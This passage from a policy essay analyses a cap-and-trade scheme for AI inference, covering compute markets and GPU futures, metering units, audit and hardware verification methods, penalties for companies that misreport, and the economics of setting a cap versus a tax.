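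*Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger experiment that Google ran in about 2009. The paper dates from the same time. Google ran its software on clusters of machines in many places, some overcrowded and others with room to spare. Managers who set quotas by hand didn't know how hard it would be for each team to move, so Google gave its engineering teams "budget dollars" and let them trade processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters, both with each other and with the company.

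Each team listed the bundles of resources that would suit it equally well and stated the most it would pay for one of them. Teams bid on bundles because processors are of little use without memory and disk space in the same place. A program then simulated a *clock auction*. Starting from a set of prices, it found the cheapest bundle for each team and dropped any team whose limit was below its price. If demand for a resource exceeded supply, the program raised that resource's price and repeated the process until nothing was oversubscribed. Everyone then paid the same price per unit for the same resource. For Ash and Birch, such a program would find demand of 15 units at a price of zero, 11.5 at 0.01 and 10.6 at 0.015, and it would stop at about 0.019.

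The starting prices were also a way to steer teams. Google multiplied the cost of each resource by a weight that rose with the share already in use:

starting price = weight(utilisation) × cost

The weight was above one for overcrowded resources and at most one for underused ones, so teams could see from the start which clusters were likely to be cheap.

Google held six auctions over several months. A typical auction had about 100 bidders and 100 kinds of resource, and the program took a few minutes to find the prices. Prices rose in the overcrowded clusters. Some large teams sold their space there and moved somewhere cheaper, while others paid much more to stay, presumably because moving would have cost them even more. The managers had not known which teams would move and which would pay to stay. Teams also got better at predicting prices. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between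 a winning team's bid and the price it paid fell from 0.92% to 0.09%. However, only half of the proposed trades in the last auction went through.

Stokely and colleagues report that Google used its machines much better as a result, but they give no comparison with similar clusters outside the market. Teams moved to the emptier clusters, which is unsurprising because the starting prices pushed them there. The experiment is good evidence that engineers will reorganise their work in response to a price, but it doesn't show that the auctions maximised the value of that work. Stokely and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't search for the best possible outcome.

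The auctions also had side effects. Some teams started buying in one auction to profit in the next, and Google had to redesign its budgeting to discourage hoarding. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation* reports similar trouble in two working auctions for research computers, where some users couldn't or wouldn't accept the uncertainty of an auction. The designers let them buy immediately at a higher price, and proposed a tax on savings. Such markets have mostly remained experiments. Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don’t Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, observed that researchers returned to the idea every few years but that it hadn't caught on.

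An inference market would differ from these auctions in two ways. Harvard and Google decided how much money each project had, so a poor but important project could still win, whereas companies would buy inference allowances with ordinary money. Google could also use a high price to decide where to add machines, which would bring the price down again, but a regulator who wanted to keep the cap would have to accept the high price.

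### Futures on the price of chips

In late 2026, companies are beginning to trade futures on the rental price of AI chips, a product that sounds similar to tradable allowances. On 3 December, a trading venue under European Union rules listed contracts for Nvidia's H100, H200, B200 and B300 chips. Compute Desk (2026), which supplies the reference prices, calls them the first compute futures on an EU-regulated venue. A smaller exchange in Bermuda already offered compute futures, according to Hindustan Times' *AI compute is the new oil—and needs a new market*.

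Futures let a company fix a price in advance. Suppose a company expects to rent H100s for a million hours next year and buys futures for those hours at $2.60 each. If the reference price rises to $3.10, the seller of the futures pays the company 50 cents an hour, or $500,000, which offsets the higher rent. If the price falls to $2.10, the company pays the seller $500,000 but saves that much on rent. Either way, it pays about $2.60 an hour in total, provided its own rent follows the reference price. The futures are settled in cash, so the company still has to find and rent the chips.

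Companies have good reason to want this protection. According to BCG, renting an H100 cost about $8 an hour at the peak in early 2024, $1.96 in late 2025 and $2.64 in April 2026. In May, Semafor reported that the rent for one of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips had doubled since February.

American exchanges are still waiting for permission. Dina (2026) reported in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* that CME Group, which runs some of the world's largest futures markets, planned to list contracts on Nvidia's H100 and B200 chips on that date. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American regulator, then extended its review to 9 November. According to Sachwert Magazin's *Die Milliardenfrage hinter dem KI-Rohstoff Rechenleistung* (2026), the regulator's concerns include manipulation and whether there are enough trades to produce a reliable price. The review now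 runs to 8 January 2027, according to *Perpetuals.com and Compute Desk Bring Benchmark-Settled GPU Compute Futures* (2026).

The worry about reliable prices is well founded, because most companies negotiate rents in private and anyone who wants a single price has to estimate it. The European contracts use an index that combines verified rental deals with published prices to estimate the American rate for a year of reserved capacity. Two startups, Silicon Data and Ornn, produce indices for the planned American futures. Silicon Data includes prices that sellers quote, while Ornn counts only completed deals. Hindustan Times' *How to turn compute into a financial asset* reported in June that Silicon Data's price for an H100 was about 10% higher than Ornn's, and had been 40% higher two months before. The news site Transformer points out that Compute Desk's index misses the biggest AI companies'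 private deals. A cloud provider could also push an index up by reporting a high price for its chips while secretly giving the customer a discount on storage.

Even with an accurate index, an hour on one chip isn't the same as an hour on another. Silicon Data found that the performance of rented Nvidia chips varied by as much as 38%. The Deutsche Börse Cloud Exchange, an earlier attempt to trade computing capacity itself, opened in 2014 and closed in 2016, largely because its founders found ordinary processors too hard to standardise. *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (Salmon, 2025) describes a plan to get around this with auctions much like Google's, in which a buyer could ask for a certain number of hours on B200s or, for slightly less money, more hours on H100s.

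### Chip time and permission to use it

An inference allowance would make it legal for a company to run a certain amount of inference, but the company would have to find the chips itself. This differs from a rental contract, which provides chips, and a future, which provides money if chips become more expensive. A company with chips but no allowances could use the chips for research or leave them idle, but it would have to pay a penalty to serve customers. If it had allowances but no chips, it could only sell the allowances.

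Supply would also work differently, because only the regulator could create allowances, however much companies offered for them. By contrast, cloud companies have a reason to install more chips when rents rise, and two traders can create a new futures contract whenever they agree on a price.

The price of allowances and the rent on chips could even move in opposite directions. If the government tightened the cap, allowances would become more expensive, but companies would need fewer chips to serve customers, and rents might fall unless researchers rented the spare chips. If rents did fall, a company that had bought chip futures would owe money on them just as the price of its allowances rose. The lower rent would cover what it owed on the futures, but it would need futures on allowances to cover their higher price.

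Allowances should be easier to trade than chip time. If each one covered 10²¹ FLOP on any chip in any city, traders would not have to compare a B200 in Virginia with an H100 in Frankfurt. The law would also require the largest companies to take part, whereas Semafor reports that big cloud companies may stay out of chip futures because they benefit from prices that outsiders can't see. The regulator could make companies report the price of every trade and then publish those prices. But under a cap, the regulator, instead of the traders, would have to work out how much inference a company ran on its B200s and its H100s.

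## What is counted and how it is metered

The invented scheme in the first section measured inference in FLOP. A government could also measure it in tokens, chip-hours or electricity, and its choice would affect which companies had to buy allowances and what they could do to avoid buying them. For the 500-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples, one allowance of 10²¹ FLOP is enough for a billion tokens. That work takes about 1,400 chip-hours on H100s running at a tenth of their peak 8-bit speed, and uses about one megawatt-hour at the chip's maximum power of 700 watts. These amounts are equivalent only for that model on that chip.

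### Four units

Tokens are the easiest unit to count because companies already bill for them. According to *Beyond Training*, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all record the tokens in each request. They also list separately the tokens used for reasoning and those taken from a cache, which stores earlier computation for reuse. But a token from a model with a trillion parameters would use up as much of an allowance as a token from a model with a billion, though it takes about a thousand times the computation. Counting tokens would therefore give companies no reason to switch to smaller models. Companies could also redesign a model's vocabulary so that the same text took fewer tokens.

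Counting FLOP takes model size into account, so it rewards small models as well as short answers. It also rewards mixture-of-experts models if the rules count only the parameters a model uses for each token. However, nobody bills for FLOP. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 has counters that track its operations, but that engineers designed them for debugging and anyone with access to the firmware can reach them. A regulator would more likely approve a number of FLOP per token for each model and multiply it by the tokens in the company's logs. The rules would have to deal with work that customers never see. For example, some services have a small model draft a few tokens ahead, have a large model check them, and throw away the wrong guesses. *Beyond Training* found no company using this method that offers an account of the drafting.

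Number formats also complicate the count. An operation is one FLOP whether it uses 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, but an H100 can do twice as many 8-bit operations per second. Nvidia's software switches between the two formats from one layer of a model to the next. A regulator could weight each operation by its number of bits. American export rules for chips do this with a measure called total processing performance, which *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) mentions as an alternative to FLOP. A company that moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic would then need half as many allowances. That makes sense if the aim is to save electricity, but not if it is to protect jobs, because the company's agents would do as much work as before.

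An annual total is simpler to compute than the quantity in Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, because under an inference cap the regulator only has to add up each company's inference once. Aguirre's proposal counts every computation that could have changed an output, even the training of other models that supplied data, so somebody would have to trace that history. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sketches chips that would log which other chips had sent them data, so that each could add up the operations behind its results.

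Cloud companies' billing records show chip-hours, the type of chip, its power draw and its network traffic. Ansari rates these records as usable now, although each provider's records cover only its own customers, and none cover the chips that other companies keep on their own premises. An idle chip-hour would use as much of an allowance as a busy one, so counting chip-hours rewards companies that keep their chips busy and penalises those that keep some spare for a surge in demand. It also requires an exchange rate between types of chip. Nvidia's white paper on the H100 lists it as 3.2 times as fast as its predecessor, the A100, when both use 16-bit arithmetic, and 6.4 times as fast when the H100 uses an 8-bit format that the A100 lacks. A company still running A100s would owe twice as many allowances under the first ratio as under the second.

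Every data centre has electricity meters. A cap on electricity would reward efficient chips and, if the meter covered the whole building, efficient cooling. But a meter can't show whether the electricity went to a chatbot, a climate simulation or a training run. None of the four companies meters electricity per request for its customers. *Beyond Training* gives this kind of metering its lowest rating, "speculative", but expects European rules on data centres' energy reporting to require it soon.

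Bornstein and Bedi would count electricity, but they use the wrong unit. They would issue allowances in megawatts for companies to use over a year. A megawatt measures the rate of energy use, so an annual budget should be in megawatt-hours, which measure the amount used. Taken literally, ten one-megawatt allowances would let a company draw up to ten megawatts at any moment. If it drew ten by day and five by night, it would use 65,700 megawatt-hours in a year. With an annual budget of 87,600 megawatt-hours, equal to drawing ten megawatts all year, it could save the difference for busy months or bank it, which a limit in megawatts doesn't allow. The benchmark in their allocation formula should likewise be in joules per FLOP instead of watts per FLOP.

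The table gives the allowances that a company would owe for the same answers after various changes.

| Change | FLOP | Tokens | Chip-hours | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with half the parameters | Half | Same | About half | About half |
| 8-bit arithmetic instead of 16-bit | Same | Same | As little as half | Less |
| One idle hour for every working hour | Same | Same | Double | Less than double |
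| Chips twice as fast for the same power | Same | Same | Half, or the same if converted to a reference chip | About half |

FLOP calculated from tokens seem the best measure for limiting how much work AI does, with chip-hours and electricity used to check the company's arithmetic. If the aim is to save electricity, the government should count megawatt-hours instead.

### How many chips OpenAI needs

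A mistake about definitions can change an estimate tenfold. Bornstein and Bedi calculate that OpenAI needs at least 120,000 H100s, worth $3.6 billion, to answer its users, but their steps are inconsistent. They start from 2.5 billion queries a day, which is about 29,000 a second, but then use 40,000 a second. They also say that a query occupies a chip for 3 seconds, but it would take 12 seconds at their figures of 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per query and an H100 running at half its top speed of 133.8 teraFLOP/s.

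With their inputs and consistent arithmetic, OpenAI needs 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the number of chips is

(2.3 × 10¹⁹) / (0.5 × 1.338 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 346,000

This is nearly three times their answer, but it is almost certainly too high, because 133.8 teraFLOP/s is the speed of the H100's general-purpose circuits. Language models do most of their arithmetic on the chip's tensor cores, which are circuits for multiplying grids of numbers. Nvidia's data sheet lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the tensor cores in 16-bit arithmetic, but that speed depends on skipping zeros in "sparse" grids. Without this shortcut, the speed is about 990 teraFLOP/s, and OpenAI would need about 47,000 chips.

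| Speed of one H100 | Chips needed | Cost at $30,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Half of 133.8 teraFLOP/s (general-purpose circuits, 16-bit) | 346,000 | $10.4 billion |
| Half of 990 teraFLOP/s (tensor cores, 16-bit) | 47,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Half of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (tensor cores, 8-bit) | 23,000 | $0.7 billion |
| A tenth of 1,979 teraFLOP/s (tensor cores, 8-bit) | 117,000 | $3.5 billion |

The last row uses the same assumption as the first section, and its result is close to Bornstein and Bedi's figure only by coincidence. All four rows describe the same queries to the same model and assume steady demand through the day. A regulator who converted FLOP into chip-hours using the first row's speed would issue about fifteen times as many allowances as one who used the third row's.

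A second measurement can expose such a mistake. Bornstein and Bedi's electricity estimate implies an average draw of about 35 megawatts. Excluding cooling, 47,000 H100s at full power would draw 33 megawatts and 346,000 would draw 242, so an auditor with a power meter could have rejected the higher count.

### From the meter to the regulator

Suppose company B from the first section rents all its chips from a cloud company and uses 7 billion H100-hours in a year, equivalent to about 800,000 chips running constantly. B's servers log the tokens in every request. B adds them up for each model, multiplies by the approved FLOP per token and reports the result. The cloud company sends the regulator its own record of B's chip-hours and electricity use, and an auditor compares that record with B's report.

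If B reports inference worth 3 million allowances, that accounts for about 4.2 billion chip-hours. B has to explain the other 2.8 billion as research, idle time or inefficiency. Once the auditor is satisfied, B surrenders 3 million allowances through a registry, an electronic ledger that records who owns each allowance and cancels those surrendered.

The regulator would also need a list of who owns the chips, to find companies that never report at all. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, mostly from public information. A government that could demand sales records should be able to trace a larger share of the chips within its borders.

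B's explanation for the 2.8 billion chip-hours is much harder to check. Software can recognise training from a cluster's power use and network traffic, and Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time. But nobody has tested them systematically against companies that disguise their work. Even if B disguised nothing, an error of 5% of its chip-hours would amount to 250,000 allowances.

The treaty proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin by checking whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists this distinction among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. It would not be enough for a cap on external inference, which also has to separate customers' requests from the company's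 own, and the two can look identical on the chip.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that auditors check whether inference reported as external really is. The check is meant for a rule that would make companies use at least 70% of their compute to serve customers, which would tempt them to report research as customer service. A cap on inference would instead tempt them to report customer service as research. That should be somewhat easier to catch, because an auditor can compare the tokens billed to customers with the tokens the company reports. This comparison doesn't work for free users, because they aren't billed.

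### Who should owe the allowances

Three parties could be liable for surrendering allowances: the developer that trained the model, the company that serves it to customers, and the operator of the data centre that houses the chips. These are often different companies. Amazon and Google, for instance, sell access to Anthropic's models through their own clouds.

The developer knows how many operations its model needs for each token, so it should have to supply that number. But it may not know how much inference other companies run with its model, and the developer of an open-weight model can't know. If an open-weight developer owed allowances for every copy, it would face an unlimited bill for work that earned it nothing.

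Data centres are few, large and hard to move, which makes them attractive to a regulator. But a building's owner may provide only space and power, and a cloud company that rents out chips generally can't tell whether its tenants are doing research or serving customers without looking at their data. If the cloud company owed allowances for all computing on its chips, research would need allowances too.

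That leaves the company that operates the model and receives the requests. It has the token logs, sets the prices and can choose a smaller model. The law would have to make clear that downstream companies owe no allowances for the same tokens. Bornstein and Bedi give Harvey AI, which makes software for lawyers, as an example of a smaller company that should get allowances. If Harvey bought its answers from OpenAI, OpenAI would surrender the allowances and include their price in Harvey's bill. If Harvey ran an open-weight model on rented chips, Harvey would owe the allowances itself.

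The other two should have supporting duties. In Aguirre's scheme, whoever has custody of the hardware reports the total computation on it to a government agency, and a cloud company could do that here. It could also refuse large orders from anyone without an account at the registry. Aguirre proposes joint and several liability for harm done by the most advanced AI, which means a victim can recover the full amount from any of the responsible parties. Applied to allowances, such a rule would let the regulator collect from the cloud company if a tenant went bankrupt. Cloud companies would probably then demand deposits, which would be hard on startups, so it might be better to make cloud companies liable only when they fail to report.

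### Checking the reports

Auditors could start now by comparing logs with invoices, interviewing staff and visiting data centres. Ansari rates inspections as ready for use, though they take a lot of labour and can't watch a site continuously. AI Futures Project would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee, and thinks that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were harsh.

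An auditor can add up tokens from recorded counts alone, but needs the text of a request to rerun it and confirm its count. Companies don't keep that text for long. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps the logs it uses to detect abuse for 30 days by default and lets approved customers opt out of storage, while Google keeps its equivalent for 60 or 90 days. An annual audit would therefore come too late for most requests. Auditors would have to take samples every month, or the law would have to require companies to store people's conversations for longer.

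Network monitoring could show whether the logs are complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and compute a hash of all the traffic. A hash is a short code that changes if the data are altered but doesn't reveal what they contain. The regulator would receive only the hashes. It could later pick some at random and require the company to produce the matching data in a secure facility, which would rerun the requests. The chance of finding a false record grows with the number of checks, as the chance of a successful attack grew with the number of attempts in the earlier formula.

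With 3,200 checks, the regulator has a 96% chance of catching a company that falsifies one record in a thousand, however many records there are. About 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching a company that falsifies one in a hundred. Falsifying one record in a thousand would gain a company little unless those records covered its largest requests, so the regulator should check large requests, such as long jobs for agents, more often than short chats.

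This method suits a cap on external inference particularly well, because an answer has to leave the building to reach a customer, while research results can stay inside for some time. But inspectors would have to make sure that no cable bypassed the device, and rerunning a request doesn't always give exactly the same output. The device is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* suggests starting with a pilot that covers only inference.

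The regulator would learn nothing about users from the hashes, but the company would have to keep the original data for as long as the rules required. That could take up to 200 gigabytes per allowance, under Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case assumption of about 200 bytes per output token. Most of the data would be packaging around the words, but hackers could steal the words themselves, or courts could demand them.

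A company could also report every token truthfully but understate the size of the model that produced it. Attestation is meant to prevent this. A protected part of the chip signs a statement about which program and model it ran, and the regulator can check the signature without seeing the prompt or the model's parameters. This method could reveal less about users than any other here. According to Nvidia, the H100 was the first AI accelerator with the necessary hardware. Ansari reported in April 2026 that the feature did not yet work across several chips at once, as large models require, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support this. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) also considers attestation practical for smaller models but not yet for the largest. *Beyond Training*, which Ansari wrote in September, expects attestation of inference to take two or three years and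 attributes the delay to companies' choices about what to offer, since much of the technology exists. Even then, a signed statement about one chip wouldn't prove that the company was running no others.

Chip licences would go further and stop a company from exceeding its allowances. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes chips that stop after a fixed number of FLOP until they receive a new licence, a limit that holds even without an internet connection. At the speed assumed at the start of this section, an H100 loaded with one allowance would stop after 58 days. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes scattering thousands of small security circuits across the chip, each controlling an essential function. Each circuit would generate a one-time number and keep its function running only if it received a licence signed for that number. Ansari calculates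 that 10,000 such circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100.

A licence reveals nothing about what users ask. Its main fault for this purpose is that a FLOP budget covers research as well as customer service, so licensing would work only on chips reserved for inference. Licensing would also let the issuer shut down an entire data centre. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such controls and that the new chips would take another four years to spread, so a scheme that depended on them couldn't start until the early 2030s.

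How good these methods need to be depends on who might cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that states could get around the hardware methods until research makes substantial progress. *Beyond Training* finds that none of its twenty mechanisms is adequate against a capable state that runs its own models. A domestic regulator has an easier job, because it can search offices, question employees under oath and prosecute executives. Logs, cloud records and auditors are probably good enough to start a national scheme, but not to verify a treaty between rivals.

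The same distinction matters for the fear of surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares Plan A's registration and inspection of chips with the rules for drugs such as Xanax, which burden factories and pharmacies without creating a police state. It adds that the American government imposed customer checks and independent performance tests on some chip exports in January 2026 with little protest. The argument is persuasive for chips, but metering inference comes much closer to people's conversations. The regulator could avoid most of the danger by collecting only each company's total for each model, but it would need to know much more if it charged extra for risky uses.

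### Penalties

Bornstein and Bedi propose that companies that exceed their allowances be "harshly penalized and taxed", but give no amount. The right amount depends on whether the company has reported its usage honestly. If it has, the registry will show any shortfall at once, and a fine somewhat above the market price is enough, provided that the company must still surrender the missing allowances later. Without that condition, the fine would cap the price of allowances, because companies would pay it whenever allowances cost more. The European carbon market fines companies €100 for each tonne not covered by an allowance, adjusted for inflation, and still requires them to surrender the missing allowances.

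False reports need a much larger penalty because the regulator will miss some of them. Suppose an allowance costs $1,000 and company B hides inference worth 100,000 allowances, which saves it $100 million. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the fine and the missing allowances together must cost B more than $1 billion for cheating to lose money on average. Better checks allow smaller fines. If the chance of discovery were nine in ten, a total of just over $111 million would be enough.

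Some AI companies lose money and couldn't pay a billion-dollar fine, so the regulator would need other threats. Under Bornstein and Bedi's formula, it could give an offender fewer free allowances the following year. It could also order cloud companies, which already know how to suspend accounts, to suspend the offender's. Suspension would hurt the offender faster than a fine, but it would also cut off the offender's customers, so a regulator might hesitate to use it against a service with hundreds of millions of users.

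## Setting the cap and changing it over time

The regulator has to decide how many allowances to issue. Carbon regulators could base that number on emissions, which change by a few per cent in a normal year. But demand for inference can more than double in a year, and so can the amount of work companies get from each operation.

### The first number

Bornstein and Bedi don't choose a total. Their formula gives each company allowances equal to the FLOP it runs multiplied by a benchmark in watts per FLOP, and the cap is the sum of those allocations. They expect the benchmark to fall each year as companies become more efficient. That alone won't reduce the total number of FLOP, though they think it will. If chips need half the power per operation and the benchmark also halves, companies receive half as many allowances but need half as many, so they can run as much as before. The total shrinks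 only if the benchmark is stricter than the average company's efficiency. It could even grow, because companies that run more also receive more allowances later.

A regulator who wanted the cap to restrict AI use could choose a harm to prevent and calculate the cap from that. The hypothetical cap of 10 million allowances was enough for about 28 million AI agents working office hours, so a government that thought its labour market could absorb 14 million agents would issue 5 million allowances. Few governments could defend such a number, and it would be easier to require a year of audited reports of AI use and then set the cap a little below the use expected for the following year.

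The weak point in setting a cap is the forecast of how much inference companies will run. Suppose they used 10 million allowances' worth last year and their use is growing 2.6-fold a year, which is Epoch AI's figure for growth in the world's computing capacity. They would need 26 million allowances this year, so a cap of 20 million would cut their use by 23%. If use grew only 1.8-fold, they would need 18 million, and the same cap would restrict nobody. By comparison, the 2009 recession reduced emissions in the European carbon market by about 12%, which was enough to disrupt the market for years.

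Given such errors, a government might start with a loose cap and tighten it. Calero sees a political case for starting any AI slowdown this way, because it is easier to tighten a limit that already exists. Calero also gives the counterargument that a government with such a power will use it even when another tool would work better.

### How efficiency loosens the cap

If the computation needed for a task falls by a factor *g* each year, then after *t* years a flat cap permits gᵗ times as much output. To hold output level, the regulator has to set

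cap in year t = (cap in year 0) / gᵗ

If *g* is 3, a flat cap lets output triple every year. To hold output level, the government would have to cut the cap by two thirds each year, from 10 million allowances to 3.3 million, then 1.1 million, then 370,000. To let output grow by half each year, it would multiply the cap by 1.5/3, halving it annually.

The regulator therefore needs to know *g*. Most of the evidence comes from prices, which also fall for reasons unrelated to computation. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effect of computation from those other causes. They multiplied the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest available price, then estimated how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. For the models that were the best value at the time, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year.

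On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the fall was 5.3-fold. Among open-weight models it was 4.6-fold. Any company with the hardware can sell access to those models, so their prices should stay close to cost, and Gundlach and colleagues attribute the difference to shrinking profit margins elsewhere. They also allow for chips getting about 30% cheaper each year for the same performance, which is a factor of 1.43. That leaves a factor of 3.2 for better models and software:

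5.3 ≈ 1.15 (margins) × 1.43 (chips) × 3.2 (computation saved)

Only the 3.2-fold saving in computation loosens a cap measured in FLOP. A regulator who mistook the whole 5.3-fold price decline for saved computation would cut the cap by that factor and shrink output by about 40% in the first year.

Even the 3.2 estimate is uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5 to 6.8. If the regulator divided the cap by 3.2 each year, output would fall by 89% in three years if the true rate was at the bottom of that range, and grow ninefold if it was at the top. The estimate also comes from prices, so a provider that kept its chips busier would appear to have saved computation. Gundlach and colleagues found no clear saving on the same test for open-weight models in general, as opposed to the best-value ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that published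 estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

Inference costs also fall at different rates for different tasks. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the cost of achieving the highest scores on GPQA-Diamond fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of achieving the lowest fell 1.7-fold. Epoch AI puts the annual decline at 9-fold to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. But the cost of running the best model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year, because the best models got bigger and reasoned for longer. Companies under a flat cap could therefore use the savings to give better answers instead of more answers.

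More recent prices are even harder to interpret. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, reports that the effective price American firms paid for tokens fell by 41% between March and September. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the year's decline to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and notes that AI chip rents rose. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports that the average price of a model service in China nearly doubled, from 6.8 yuan in late 2025 to 13.46 yuan this year, but this does not mean that Chinese models became half as efficient.

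Du (2026) finds in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, with no clear trend for flagship models. These are prices per token, so a task that takes ten times as many tokens may not get cheaper when the price falls.

### Rebound

When a task gets cheaper, people do more of it. The British economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased coal consumption. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had fallen by more than 90% since 2023, yet spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Phillips writes that by the end of November use was still surging but spending had slowed sharply, most of all at the firms that use AI the most.

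Whether greater efficiency reduces total computation depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the computation and price per task both fall by two-thirds. With an elasticity of 0.5, people would do 1.7 times as many tasks, and total computation would fall by 42%. With an elasticity of 1.1, they would do 3.3 times as many, and total computation would rise by 12%. With an elasticity of 1, total computation would not change.

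*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* gives a preliminary estimate of just above one for the short-run elasticity. At that level, efficiency gains alone would not reduce total computation. The elasticity is probably higher over several years, since businesses need time to find new uses for cheaper inference.

A binding cap stops total computation from rebounding, so efficiency gains change the price of allowances instead. Each gain makes an allowance more valuable if the elasticity of demand is above one and less valuable if it is below one. In the second case, enough progress could leave companies with more allowances than they want.

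### Fixing the quantity or fixing the price

A government could avoid choosing a quantity by taxing inference and letting companies decide how much to run. The standard comparison of the two approaches is Martin Weitzman's article *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), which considers a regulator who must act before knowing how much cutting back will cost companies. A cap fixes the quantity but leaves the price uncertain, while a tax does the reverse. A cap is better if the harm from one more unit rises steeply as use grows, because getting the quantity wrong can then do a lot of damage. A tax is better if the cost of cutting one more unit rises more steeply than the harm does.

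In symbols, the expected advantage of the tax over the cap is

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about the cost of cutting one more unit, and C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as the cuts get deeper. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of another cut changes, which is negative because the first cuts prevent the most harm. The tax is the better choice if C″ is larger than the absolute value of B″.

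In an invented example, a regulator expects the 10 millionth allowance to be worth $1,000 to companies and to do $1,000 of harm. For each million fewer allowances companies use, the last one is worth $200 more to them. Demand then turns out to be higher than expected, making every allowance worth $400 more. A cap keeps use at 10 million and the price rises to $1,400, while a tax of $1,000 lets use rise to 12 million. The best level of use lies in between, where the value of the last allowance equals the harm it does.

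| Rise in harm per allowance for each extra million | Best level of use | Use under the cap | Use under the tax | Better choice on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 11.6 million | 10 million | 12 million | Tax, by $300 million a year |
| $500 | 10.6 million | 10 million | 12 million | Cap, by $600 million a year |

The last column comes from the formula, on the assumption that demand is equally likely to be $400 higher or $400 lower.

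Carbon emissions from data centres belong in the first row. Warming depends on the carbon dioxide that has built up in the atmosphere, so the last tonne emitted in a year does about as much damage as the first. Job losses probably start in the first row too, but move towards the second row if workers lose their jobs faster than unemployment offices and retraining schemes can handle.

Weitzman's formula assumes smooth curves, so it doesn't strictly apply when harm jumps at some threshold of use. In that case, a tax could let use run past the threshold, while a cap set below it would not. To set such a cap, the regulator must know roughly where the threshold is. Calero's rule on caps and taxes follows the same reasoning. Calero adds that a tax makes the cost to industry more predictable, whereas a cap that is too tight could ruin companies that the government meant only to slow.

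Since most of the harms that depend on *total* inference rise smoothly, Weitzman's result favours a tax over a fixed cap. The one good argument for a cap comes from the economist Robert Stavins, who showed in 1996 that a cap does better when demand and harm rise together unexpectedly. Weitzman's basic formula assumes that surprises about the two are unrelated. With AI, they seem likely to rise together. A breakthrough that made agents much more useful would raise the demand for inference, and each allowance would also replace more workers. If the harm per allowance rose by $400 along with its value, the best level of use in the example would still be 10 million, the level set by the cap. The tax would have let use grow by a fifth just as each allowance became more harmful.

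### Taxes on tokens and compute

Economists have already proposed such taxes, mostly to raise money. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) discuss a "token tax" on the AI output that companies sell to users, along with general taxes on consumption. Bornstein and Bedi think a token tax is promising because it penalises wasteful use. Calero notes that a tax on deployment would raise revenue just as AI might be reducing what governments collect from wages.

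In 2026 the idea reached mainstream politics under the name "compute tax". Business Report, summarising an article in The Wall Street Journal, says the politician Andrew Yang and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have commented on versions of it. Supporters disagree about whether the purpose is to redistribute wealth, slow automation or pay for social services. Critics say it would hold back innovation or simply raise costs for businesses that use AI.

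The purpose matters because a tax that raises a lot of money may do little to slow the use of AI. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) survey taxes on compute and tokens, as well as state-issued compute permits, but they do not aim to slow the use of AI. They expect income to flow increasingly to the owners of chips and robots, and conclude that governments could reduce inequality most durably by spreading that income, through shares in capital for everyone or a basic income funded by taxes on capital.

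The tax rate would have to be high to reduce use much. Bornstein and Bedi discuss a tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. One allowance of inference on the 500-billion-parameter model uses about a megawatt-hour, so the tax would come to roughly $50. Renting H100s to do the same work would cost about $3,700 at April's price of $2.64 an hour. The tax would be about 1.4% of that rent, so with an elasticity near one it would reduce use by about 1.4%. A tax of $1 per million tokens would be far higher, at $1,000 per allowance.

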